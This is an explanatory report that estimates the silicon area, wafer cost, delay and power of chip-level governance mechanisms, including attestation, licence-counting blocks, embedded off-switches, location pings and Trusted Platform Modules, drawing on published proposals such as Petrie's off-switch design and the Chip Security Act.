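# What security and licensing hardware would add to the cost, power and speed of ordinary chips

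## What governance silicon is and how chip costs are counted

Governance silicon is circuitry in a chip that lets an outside party verify, limit or count the chip's use. Typical parts are a secret key that ordinary software cannot read, logic that signs statements about the device and its software (attestation), and a protected counter that records or rations work. Engineers developed these parts for commercial reasons. Many laptops check the signature on their start-up code before running it, and phones keep payment keys in an isolated part of the processor. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using the same parts to show a regulator, a treaty partner or a manufacturer how much computation a chip has performed, and to slow or stop the chip once its permission runs out.

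Nearly all of these proposals concern AI accelerators, the data-centre processors that sell for thousands of dollars each. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, suggests exempting non-AI chips and some gaming graphics processors. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule confined to them would leave almost all chips unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues reason that leading-edge AI chips are already so expensive that extra features would plausibly add only a small percentage to their cost. That percentage depends on the price of the chip. Fifty cents of added parts would be negligible in a $20,000 accelerator but would multiply the cost of a ten-cent microcontroller by six.

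The exemption may not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of AI capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, treats this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on computing power. Distributed training also threatens the exemption. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections, and one such run exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes hard caps on the operations a chip may perform, acknowledges that per-chip caps are less effective when a developer splits one large job into many small ones. If smaller and more scattered hardware can do the work, the rules will have to cover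 less powerful chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect that cheaper hardware may one day need monitoring, and they recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year.

Any rule needs a lower boundary, and the cost per chip should help decide where it goes. A cheap microcontroller performs perhaps ten million arithmetic operations a second. A billion of them, losing no time to communication, would need about 30 years to reach the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Laptops, phones and games consoles are therefore much more plausible candidates for coverage than toys and thermostats. Ansari also cites two objections to lowering the boundary at all. Mueller argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. Puri argues that thresholds low enough to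 catch small AI systems would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business use.

No published study seems to estimate the cost of these controls for every class of device, though that is hard to prove. Ansari criticizes policy proposals for invoking on-chip metering and kill switches without assessing whether anyone could build them or at what cost. He then rates the mechanisms by technical readiness but gives cost figures for only a few. An estimate for ordinary chips therefore has to start from the circuits themselves.

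### Four functions and the circuits behind them

Protected key storage holds a secret number, called a private key, where only one small block of circuitry can read it. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The storage needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and a small controller that accepts requests to use the key but has no command for reading it out.

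Key provisioning gives each chip its own private key and records the matching public key outside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues prefer to generate the pair on the chip, because a private key created elsewhere has to be copied in and someone has to be trusted to delete the original. Generating the pair on the chip requires a random number generator and a signature engine. The generator is often a set of free-running oscillators whose jitter supplies unpredictable bits. The signature engine, the arithmetic unit for public-key cryptography, computes the public key from the private one. A registry then stores the public key with the chip's identity.

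Attestation works by challenge and response. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip runs its firmware through a hash function, which condenses any amount of data into a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes. The signature engine signs the fingerprint together with the verifier's number. The verifier then checks the signature against the registry and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.

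Licence counting needs the most parts. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a short signed message containing a device number, a serial number and an allowance of work. The chip checks the signature with the licence provider's public key, which sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. It also checks that the device number matches its own and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, then adds the allowance to a protected count. A meter reduces the count as the chip works. The meter uses familiar technology, since modern processors already count clock cycles, arithmetic operations and memory transfers to help programmers tune their code. Users can reset those counters, but they must not be able to reset a licensing counter. Intel already licenses hardware features commercially through Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of certain server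 chips once the customer has paid.

| Function | Random number generator | Hash | Signature engine | Non-volatile memory | Small controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected key storage | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Key provisioning | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Attestation | for some signature schemes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Licence counting | if the chip issues its own challenges | yes | yes | yes, rewritable or with spare fuses | yes |

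Because the rows overlap, adding up separate prices for the four functions would count the signature engine three times. A chip that can already attest, for example, has almost everything it needs to check a licence. The right baseline also depends on which circuits a chip already has. A phone processor that already contains all five needs mostly new firmware and a protected counter, while a bare microcontroller needs everything.

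### From gates to square millimetres

Engineers measure the size of a logic block in gate equivalents, found by dividing the block's area by that of a simple two-input gate made on the same manufacturing process. This lets them compare designs across process nodes, the successive generations of chip manufacturing with names such as 180 nm or 40 nm. A block of 10,000 gate equivalents is a useful example because it is close to the roughly 9,000 gates that Ansari reports for the signature check in Petrie's embedded off-switch, a licence-checking block for accelerators. A two-input gate contains four transistors, so 10,000 gates come to about 40,000 transistors.

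The conversion to area takes one multiplication and one allowance for waste:

area = number of gates × area of one gate ÷ share of the space that gates can fill

One gate occupies about 10 square micrometres in a typical 180 nm cell library and about 0.8 at 40 nm, though libraries vary by roughly a fifth. Gates can fill roughly 75 per cent of a block's area, and wiring and gaps take up the rest. At 180 nm the 10,000-gate specimen block therefore needs 10,000 × 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 133,000 square micrometres (0.133 mm²). At 40 nm the same calculation gives 0.011 mm².

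### From wafers to cents

Chip factories sell processed wafers, so the price of a square millimetre follows from the price of a wafer:

cost per good mm² = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × share of the wafer that ends up in working chips)

The last term accounts for the wafer's unusable rim, the lanes where the saw cuts, and the chips that fail. For small chips on mature processes, 85 per cent is a reasonable round figure.

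Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, rarely publish prices by node, but an average can be calculated from their accounts. According to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026), the Chinese foundry earned $634.4 million from wafers in that quarter and shipped the equivalent of 1.448 million 8-inch wafers, an average of $438 each. This average covers a wide range of processes. Those of 150 and 180 nm brought in only 5 per cent of revenue, while those of 350 nm and coarser brought in 31 per cent and those of 65 nm and finer 28 per cent. Hua Hong's gross margin was also low, at 13.0 per cent in that quarter, compared with the 32.5 per cent that the Taiwanese foundry UMC (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026. If Hua Hong had the same production costs but earned UMC's margin, its average wafer would sell for about $565.

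Prices have also risen since. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report April 2026* (2026) records price increases for 8-inch wafers at several Asian foundries, including Hua Hong, in the first quarter of 2026. Mature-node prices rose a further 5 to 15 per cent between the first and second quarters, according to AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Foundry Prices Climb as Capacity Tightens Across All Nodes* (2026). For a 180 nm wafer in 2026, $500 is a mid-range figure.

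The 40 nm process runs on 12-inch wafers, and the evidence for its price is poorer. *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, in Tom's Hardware, lists rumoured prices at TSMC, the largest foundry. It gives $2,600 for a 40 nm wafer, but dates that price to 2008 and notes that all such quotes are approximate. Adding 15 per cent for the recent price increases gives about $3,000, which is probably too high for so old a process. The low estimate uses the industry's conversion in SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026), which counts one 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, the ratio of their areas. At $500 per 8-inch wafer, a 12-inch wafer would cost $1,125. The worked example uses the high estimate of $3,000.

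| Step | 180 nm | 40 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one gate | 10 µm² | 0.8 µm² |
| Area of a 10,000-gate block | 0.133 mm² | 0.011 mm² |
| Wafer area | 31,400 mm² | 70,700 mm² |
| Wafer price | $500 | $3,000 |
| Cost per good mm² | 1.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Cost of the block | 0.25 cents | 0.05 cents |

So the logic costs a quarter of a cent at 180 nm and a twentieth of a cent at 40 nm. Errors in the inputs make little difference. If a 180 nm wafer cost $1,000, the logic would still cost only half a cent, and at the low price for a 40 nm wafer it would cost a fiftieth of a cent.

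The block costs more to make on the older process, even though the silicon costs less than half as much per square millimetre, because the gates are more than twelve times as large. This puts the cheapest products at a disadvantage, since they tend to use old processes. On a 1 mm² die, the block would take up 13 per cent of the area at 180 nm and about 1 per cent at 40 nm.

### Where the larger costs lie

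If 10,000 gates cost a fraction of a cent, an added cost of several cents per chip must have other sources. One is the rest of the security block, which can be much larger than its control logic. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes a small open-source processor with added hardware that encrypts sensor readings as they arrive. It was built on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rewire, so its size is measured in lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic element. The circuits that control who may read the sensor took 168 lookup tables, 5.3 per cent of those added. The encryption engines took most of the rest. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports a similar split in a high-end product, a 7 nm security module for computing on data that two parties hold in secret shares. The logic that enforces the security policy occupies 0.009 mm², or 6 per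 cent of the area the design adds. A 256-kilobyte memory takes 23 per cent and one arithmetic unit 61 per cent. At the $10,000 that Tom's Hardware lists for a 7 nm wafer, the policy logic would cost about 0.15 cents and the whole module, at 0.384 mm², about 6 cents.

Non-volatile memory can raise the cost of the whole wafer. Fuses and antifuses, which a factory can write once and never reset, usually fit into a standard process, but flash memory, which the chip can rewrite, needs extra manufacturing steps. If these steps raised the wafer price by 20 per cent, a 2 mm² die at 180 nm would cost about 0.75 cents more, three times the price of the specimen block, however few bits the counter used. Many microcontrollers already have flash for their programs and would not incur this cost, so a licensing counter is much cheaper to add to them than to microcontrollers that run from fixed memory. Processes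 with built-in non-volatile memory were Hua Hong's largest line in the last quarter of 2025, at 27 per cent of revenue, with microcontrollers and smart-card chips driving the growth.

Factories test every chip on a machine, and each new circuit lengthens the test. If the tester costs $100 an hour to run, an extra tenth of a second costs 0.28 cents, slightly more than the entire 180 nm block, though factories divide the charge by testing many chips at once. Keys add more steps. *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design* (Leef, 2022) lists an enrolment stage, in which a secure server collects each chip's identity when the chip first powers up at wafer test, then the injection of keys, and later a personalisation stage when the chip goes onto its circuit board. Unlike ordinary testing, which treats all chips alike, this provisioning has to handle each chip individually and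 keep a record of it.

A separate security chip costs more than a block built into the processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers both building the meter into new chips and retrofitting existing ones with a secure module. A built-in block shares the processor's die, package, power supply and most of its testing. A secure element, which is a small tamper-resistant chip for keys, needs its own, along with space on the board and a few pins on the main processor. The metal pad that connects a chip to one pin measures roughly 60 micrometres on a side, so three pads cover as much silicon as the whole 10,000-gate block at 40 nm.

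The fixed development cost per chip depends more on volume than on anything physical. Leef, then in charge of secure microelectronics for Microsoft's Azure cloud business, put the cost of designing even a low-complexity system on a chip at more than $30 million. If security work took 5 per cent of a $30 million budget, a share chosen only for illustration, it would cost $1.5 million. That is 0.15 cents per chip over a billion chips, but 15 cents per chip over ten million, which is sixty times the price of the logic at 180 nm. Large manufacturers therefore have an advantage, as do small ones that can reuse a design someone else has paid for. Leef notes that mid-sized chip companies often lack the expertise and the economic motive to add security. He also gives sample weights that a designer might attach to competing goals. For a lawn sprinkler, he weights size at 7, power at 9 and security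 at 1; for a mobile phone, he weights size and power at 9 and security at 7.

### Three kinds of delay

Startup delays should also be counted separately from slowdowns during work, because a tenth of a second lost at startup is lost only once each time the device starts, while a tenth of a second lost in every second of work adds up for as long as the device runs.

Start-up delay occurs each time the device powers on, while the chip hashes its firmware and checks the signature. Most of the delay scales with the amount of code. On a 48 MHz microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of firmware, a hardware hash engine that takes in one byte per clock cycle finishes in about 5 milliseconds, while software that needs 50 cycles per byte takes over a quarter of a second. Users of a washing machine wouldn't notice either delay, but a sensor that switches on every minute just long enough to take a reading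 would use much of its battery on software hashing.

Each attestation or licence check delays the chip, and the share of time lost is the length of one check multiplied by how often checks happen. A check of 100 milliseconds takes about a millionth of the chip's time if it happens daily, and a tenth if it happens every second. Regulators control this share through the size of each licence, since smaller allowances need more frequent renewal. The share can be small even when checks are frequent. The 7 nm module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* spends about 2.8 milliseconds on checking in each query to a small language model, less than 0.1 per cent of the query's total time.

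Some security functions slow the main workload for as long as it runs. Encrypting everything that passes between the processor and its memory can slow it considerably, but counting clock cycles doesn't slow it at all, because the counter works alongside the processor. O'Gara and colleagues warn that trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that run protected programs, may add unacceptable delay to some AI workloads. They suggest using a separate security component to avoid slowing the chip, which works only if the main data stream bypasses that component. In another proposed design, a guard processor handles everything that enters or leaves an accelerator. Ansari says no publication has yet addressed how much this would reduce performance.

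Continuous slowing also costs money, because an owner whose chips all run 1 per cent slower needs about 1 per cent more of them to do the same work. The loss is $200 on a $20,000 accelerator. On a busy one-dollar microcontroller it is about a cent, four times the cost of the specimen block at 180 nm. Most microcontrollers are not busy, however. A sensor that sleeps 99 per cent of the time has cycles to spare, so the slowdown shortens its battery life instead of requiring more chips.

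## Licence-checking blocks in AI accelerators

The most explicit estimate of how much circuitry security and licensing hardware would add is for an expensive chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across an AI accelerator. Petrie counts the transistors in one block and calculates that 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator. Using many blocks provides redundancy, since each works independently and can stop part of the chip. A cheap processor could make do with one block, so the transistor count of a single block is more useful for ordinary chips.

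### The licence cycle

Each block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the licence issuer, such as a regulator. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops logic that the chip needs to work. In Petrie's simplest example, that logic is a switch that sends data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address.

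Petrie's main design ties each licence to a fresh random number, so a licence can't be used twice and the chip doesn't need to keep any records after shutdown. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip has to keep the serial number of the last licence it accepted, even with the power off. Petrie's design also needs no private key, because its blocks only check signatures.

The drawback is that the chip loses its remaining allowance at every shutdown, and after start-up it can do no licensed work until it has requested and received a new licence from the issuer. This hardly matters for an accelerator that runs for months, but a sensor that cuts its own power between readings would need a new licence for every reading.

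### From 9,000 gates to half a per cent

Nearly all of a block consists of the signature check. Petrie uses ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, and cites a compact circuit by Wenger and Hutter with fewer than 9,000 gates. The random number generator is tiny by comparison, at about 70 transistors. At four transistors per gate, 9,000 gates come to 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

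10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion transistors = 0.5 per cent

Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie seems to assume about 1,000 blocks. He uses 1,000 per chip in a footnote on the lifetime number of licences, and he expects the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, enough for some 600 blocks at 16 bytes each. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes. With 1,000 blocks, the blocks' share of the chip's transistors falls to 0.05 per cent.

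A block's share of a chip's transistors can differ from its share of the area, because designers pack some circuits much more tightly than others. The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process, in which a two-input gate occupies about 0.032 square micrometres. If gates fill 75 per cent of the space, a 10,000-gate block needs about 430 square micrometres. Ten thousand such blocks need 4.3 mm², or 0.53 per cent of the H100's 814 mm² die. Petrie's shortcut is nearly right for the logic because the H100's average transistor density happens to be close to that of ordinary logic.

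The logic costs almost nothing to make. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and 60 per cent of its area ends up in working accelerators, a lower share than for small chips because large dies waste more of the wafer. A good square millimetre then costs about 42 cents, and all 10,000 blocks together cost about $1.80, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the price of a $20,000 accelerator.

### Costs outside the gate count

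Petrie's estimate has no separate entry for a hash function, which ECDSA needs to reduce each message to the short fingerprint it signs. A compact circuit for SHA-256, the usual choice, adds roughly 10,000 gates. The signature engine might be able to run the hash in software instead, which would save those gates but take longer. The blocks also need wires to carry random numbers out and licences in. Petrie suggests that one of the small control processors already on Nvidia's chips could collect and distribute these messages, but the wires would still have to cross the die. If the hash and the wiring tripled the area, the blocks would take up 1.6 per cent of the die and cost about $5.50.

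The engineering work could easily cost more than that. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate physical design, the stage at which engineers place circuits and route the wires between them. Each block sits on a path that data must take and can delay the signal, so he recommends placing blocks where the chip has time to spare. Factory testing also becomes harder, because a block that starts with no allowance will stop its part of the chip. The factory therefore needs either valid licences or a special test mode.

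Petrie doesn't estimate the cost of this work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that designing a more complicated security processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is $3 million to $12 million, or $3 to $12 per chip when spread over a million accelerators. Spread over a billion ordinary chips, it is 0.3 to 1.2 cents each, still more than the quarter of a cent that a 10,000-gate block costs at 180 nm.

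Compact signature engines are slow because they save area by running the whole calculation on a few small arithmetic units. One check can take around a million clock cycles, or about a millisecond at 1 GHz and 21 milliseconds on a 48 MHz microcontroller. This delay is harmless at the two licences per block per day that Petrie assumes in a footnote, especially if each block checks its next licence before the current one runs out.

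The paper gives no figure for power either. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and its transistors leak some current even when idle. If leakage accounts for a fifth of that power and is proportional to area, blocks covering 0.5 per cent of the die would add roughly 0.7 watts. The signature engines would draw more while running, but they would run only for moments each day.

The issuer would also have to sign every licence. A million accelerators with 10,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day would require about 230,000 signatures per second, which a few dozen ordinary server cores could produce. A billion phones with one licence a day would need only about 12,000 per second, because each would have a single block rather than thousands of redundant ones.

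### Designs that replace gates with memory

Petrie sketches three other kinds of block, so that a weakness in one kind would not affect the whole chip. One of them has no random number generator. It combines its identity number with a count of the licences it has used to produce a number that never repeats. The block stores the count in write-once antifuses so that it survives a loss of power. Each licence uses up one antifuse, so daily licences over five years would take 1,826, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 bits.

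That is a small memory for one block, but 10,000 blocks would need 20 million bits, which the half-per-cent estimate does not include. The blocks would also need a high-voltage source to write the antifuses, though several could share one. A single counter would be enough for a small processor.

Another kind of block replaces public-key signatures with AES, a standard cipher in which the block and the issuer share a secret key. Petrie, citing a 2018 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues, gives an area of 20 square micrometres for a 40 nm AES core with protection against leaking its key. That figure cannot be the area of a complete core. At 0.8 square micrometres per gate, with gates filling 75 per cent of the space, that area holds about 19 gates. AES works on 128 bits at a time, and storing those bits alone takes about 640 gates.

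The smallest published AES circuits use around 2,000 gates, and protecting them against leakage usually makes them several times larger. At 40 nm, 2,000 to 10,000 gates would occupy about 2,100 to 10,700 square micrometres, 100 to 500 times Petrie's figure. He may have made a thousandfold error in the units. If he meant 20,000 square micrometres, that area would hold about 19,000 gates, which is large for a compact core but possible.

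The mistake only slightly weakens Petrie's argument, because modern gates are so small. He concludes that tens of thousands of AES blocks would fit in less than 1 per cent of an accelerator's die, which is true if each block takes 2,000 gates. If each takes 10,000, about 19,000 blocks would fill 1 per cent of an H100's die.

The last kind of block uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block's antifuses and gives the issuer a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the issuer must reply with the bits stored there. Every licence reveals some of the secret, so Petrie makes these licences monthly and adds a one-second delay to each random number and each check.

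| Type of block | Main checking circuit | One-time memory per block | One-time memory for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, random number | about 9,000 gates | none | none |
| Signature, licence count | about 9,000 gates | 2,000 bits | 20 million bits |
| AES with a shared key | roughly 2,000–10,000 gates | 256 bits | 2.6 million bits |
| Shared secret bits | simple comparison logic | 10,000 bits | 100 million bits |

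### Reusing what the accelerator already has

Most accelerators already contain much of this circuitry, so new blocks may be unnecessary. Ansari groups the 20 mechanisms under monitoring, verification and enforcement. Counting operations on the chip falls on the third step of a four-step scale from deployable today to speculative. That step, "requires R&D", means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter: Petrie's scattered blocks, a single guard processor, and the performance counters that chips already have, which are the cheapest option.

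On the H100, these counters even measure power and traffic on the chip's external links. To turn one into a licence meter, designers would add a register for the licensed maximum, a circuit that compares the count with that maximum, and a lock that stops ordinary software from changing either. A 64-bit counter with these additions takes roughly 1,000 gates, a tenth the size of a signature-checking block, and would cost about 0.025 cents at 180 nm. Ansari considers reused counters the weakest of the three options because their designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible to firmware. The chip would also need a way to check the licence that sets the maximum.

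Firmware can also check licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme for chips that already check the signature on their firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and have some protected non-volatile memory. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. The licences contain the same items as those O'Gara and colleagues describe, with the allowance measured in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 GHz.

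The scheme adds no silicon, so it has to use the chip's existing memory. The chip can record each used licence by blowing one of its spare fuses, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds remain. Weekly licences over five years would use 260 fuses and monthly ones 60, so a chip with few spares would need longer licences. Alternatively, the chip could request a new licence each time it starts, which requires no record.

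Petrie estimates that the firmware route would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, though he notes that the details of the chips are not public. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop new metering hardware, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The firmware route has a low cost because it relies on security features the chips already have. A bare microcontroller lacks these features, and adding them would be the main cost of licensing.

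### A processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious system called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and signs statements about its activity, for example that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. Existing open-source security cores such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are candidates for this processor. The processor and the accelerator sit inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

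The guarantee processor need not be large. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5 per cent of that chip's computing power. Handling the accelerator's data traffic adds more overhead. In the strictest version of the design, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor uses to inspect, encrypt or block the data.

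Ansari's statement that no publication has addressed the performance cost of this arrangement is only partly right, because Petrie and Aarne had made a rough estimate of the encryption load a year earlier, in April 2025. They assume 75 arithmetic operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, then compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations that an H100 can perform each second:

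share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of H100 computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the link to the host computer | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| NVLink, the link between accelerators | 900 billion | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

The printed formula for PCIe uses the memory's bandwidth by mistake, but the result of 0.5 per cent matches the PCIe bandwidth given elsewhere in the paper. On a $20,000 accelerator, 3 per cent of the computing power is worth $600 and 11 per cent $2,200. Petrie's 10,000 blocks cost a few dollars because they handle only short messages, while an interlock has to process the chip's entire workload.

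These percentages are probably too high for a well-designed interlock, since a dedicated encryption engine uses far less energy and area than general arithmetic units. Network cards with built-in encryption already handle up to 100 billion bytes per second, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card, where it would process only the traffic between machines. Dedicated hardware can also prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, which keeps the delay close to zero. However, no one has measured the delay of a complete interlock, and Petrie and Aarne note that the H100's existing encryption of PCIe traffic slows communication.

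Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. By that standard, encrypting NVLink traffic would need a legal requirement, and encrypting memory would need more than a legal requirement, unless dedicated engines reduced the cost.

By the same formula, a phone processor that performs 45 trillion operations per second and moves 80 billion bytes per second to and from memory would use 13 per cent of its computing power for encryption. Petrie and Aarne describe a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which works out at $10 to $100 per chip if spread over a million accelerators, or 1 to 10 cents per phone if spread over a billion phones.

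### Location checks without new silicon

Governments currently show most interest in a function that may need no new circuits at all. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips have stayed where their buyers said they would be. A ping-based check uses the same challenge and response as attestation, but the server sits at a known location and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

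maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away. For this check, the chip needs a private key, a signature engine and a network connection. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because its chips already have the communication hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its processors can already gather the necessary data.

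The best-known cost figure comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They estimate that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million accelerators, that is less than a dollar each. Ansari adds that Brass and Aarne's plan calls for several dozen servers.

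Later work is more cautious about cost. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Much of the difference may be because the paper covers a larger system, with a certified outside operator, central reporting and physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

The CSET team compared pings with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost and the expected number of diverted chips found in each. In October 2026, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This doesn't show that either method is worth its cost. Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations.

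The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose this requirement, using techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits. This first stage would therefore add little or no silicon. Stronger mechanisms could follow after a further study, perhaps four years after enactment.

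The industry disagrees about whether even this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

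By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had not become law, but its chances had improved. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-export measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval that three export-control bills needed to be added to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of those three, but congressional leaders had yet to release the final text.

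The Act would not require anything like Petrie's off-switch. An advocacy page, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The page describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the quoted clause does not prohibit them.

Location checks would be harder to extend to the cheapest chips. A phone already has a network connection and protected keys, but many microcontrollers have neither, and adding a radio would cost far more than the signature logic. Slow signing also makes the location estimate less precise, because each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. A microcontroller that takes 21 milliseconds to sign would add about 3,100 km, unless the server knew the signing time precisely enough to subtract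 it.

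## Trusted Platform Modules as separate chips and as firmware

Many personal computers already have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that contains protected keys and attestation logic. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the specification, and Windows 11 officially requires a TPM that meets version 2.0. Manufacturers supply TPMs as separate (discrete) chips and as firmware that runs on hardware the computer already has. Both provide nearly the same functions, so their costs can be compared. A newer alternative is the integrated TPM, a dedicated block inside the processor.

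### Measuring software and signing the result

A TPM contains a set of registers that return to a known value whenever the computer restarts. During start-up, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then "extends" a register. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring PC firmware, describes this as hashing the register's old value together with the new measurement:

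new register value = hash(old register value, measurement)

The final value depends on all the measurements and their order. Software can extend a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a program that runs late in start-up cannot erase the record of an earlier one. The TPM only keeps this record and does not stop unapproved software from running.

The registers need very little memory. The SLB9672, a common discrete TPM, has 24 of them, according to Infineon's *OPTIGA TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx Datasheet* (2024). At 32 bytes each, they hold 768 bytes. Microsoft's *TPM Extend Operation Performance*, a certification test from the Windows 8 era, requires a TPM to extend a register with a measurement in less than 20 milliseconds, so 50 measurements at start-up would take less than a second.

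To find out what a computer has loaded, a verifier requests a quote from the TPM, an attestation in which the TPM signs the values of chosen registers and the verifier's random number. The TPM is not allowed to sign quotes with its endorsement key, the permanent key that identifies it, so it generates a separate attestation key. Before trusting a quote, the verifier has to check the endorsement key's certificate and confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM.

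The SLB9672 has most of the functions that governance silicon would need. It stores keys, signs quotes, and ships with three endorsement keys and their certificates. It can also check signatures and increase protected counters, so it could verify a licence and record its serial number. But it cannot measure how much work the main processor does, because it receives only the commands that software sends it, so a reliable meter would still have to be built into the processor.

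### What a separate chip costs

A discrete TPM is a complete small computer. Infineon's *OPTIGA Trusted Platform Module SLB9672_2.0 v15 Security Target* (2025) lists a 32-bit processor with a 100 MHz clock, three kinds of memory, a random number generator, and accelerators for public-key cryptography, AES and hashing.

The electronics distributor Mouser listed several versions of the SLB9672 in 2026. The newer FW16 firmware is for embedded systems, while the FW15 version meets Microsoft's certification criteria for Windows, according to its datasheet. Another distributor, DigiKey, lists similar prices on its page *SLB9672XU20FW1524XTMA1*.

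| Quantity | FW16, −40 to 85 °C (Mouser) | FW15, −40 to 85 °C (DigiKey) | FW15, −20 to 85 °C (Mouser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.35 | $4.23 | $4.40 |
| 100 | $2.75 | $2.67 | $2.55 |
| 1,000 | $2.46 | $2.39 | $2.00 |
| 5,000 | $2.34 | $2.27 | $1.91 |

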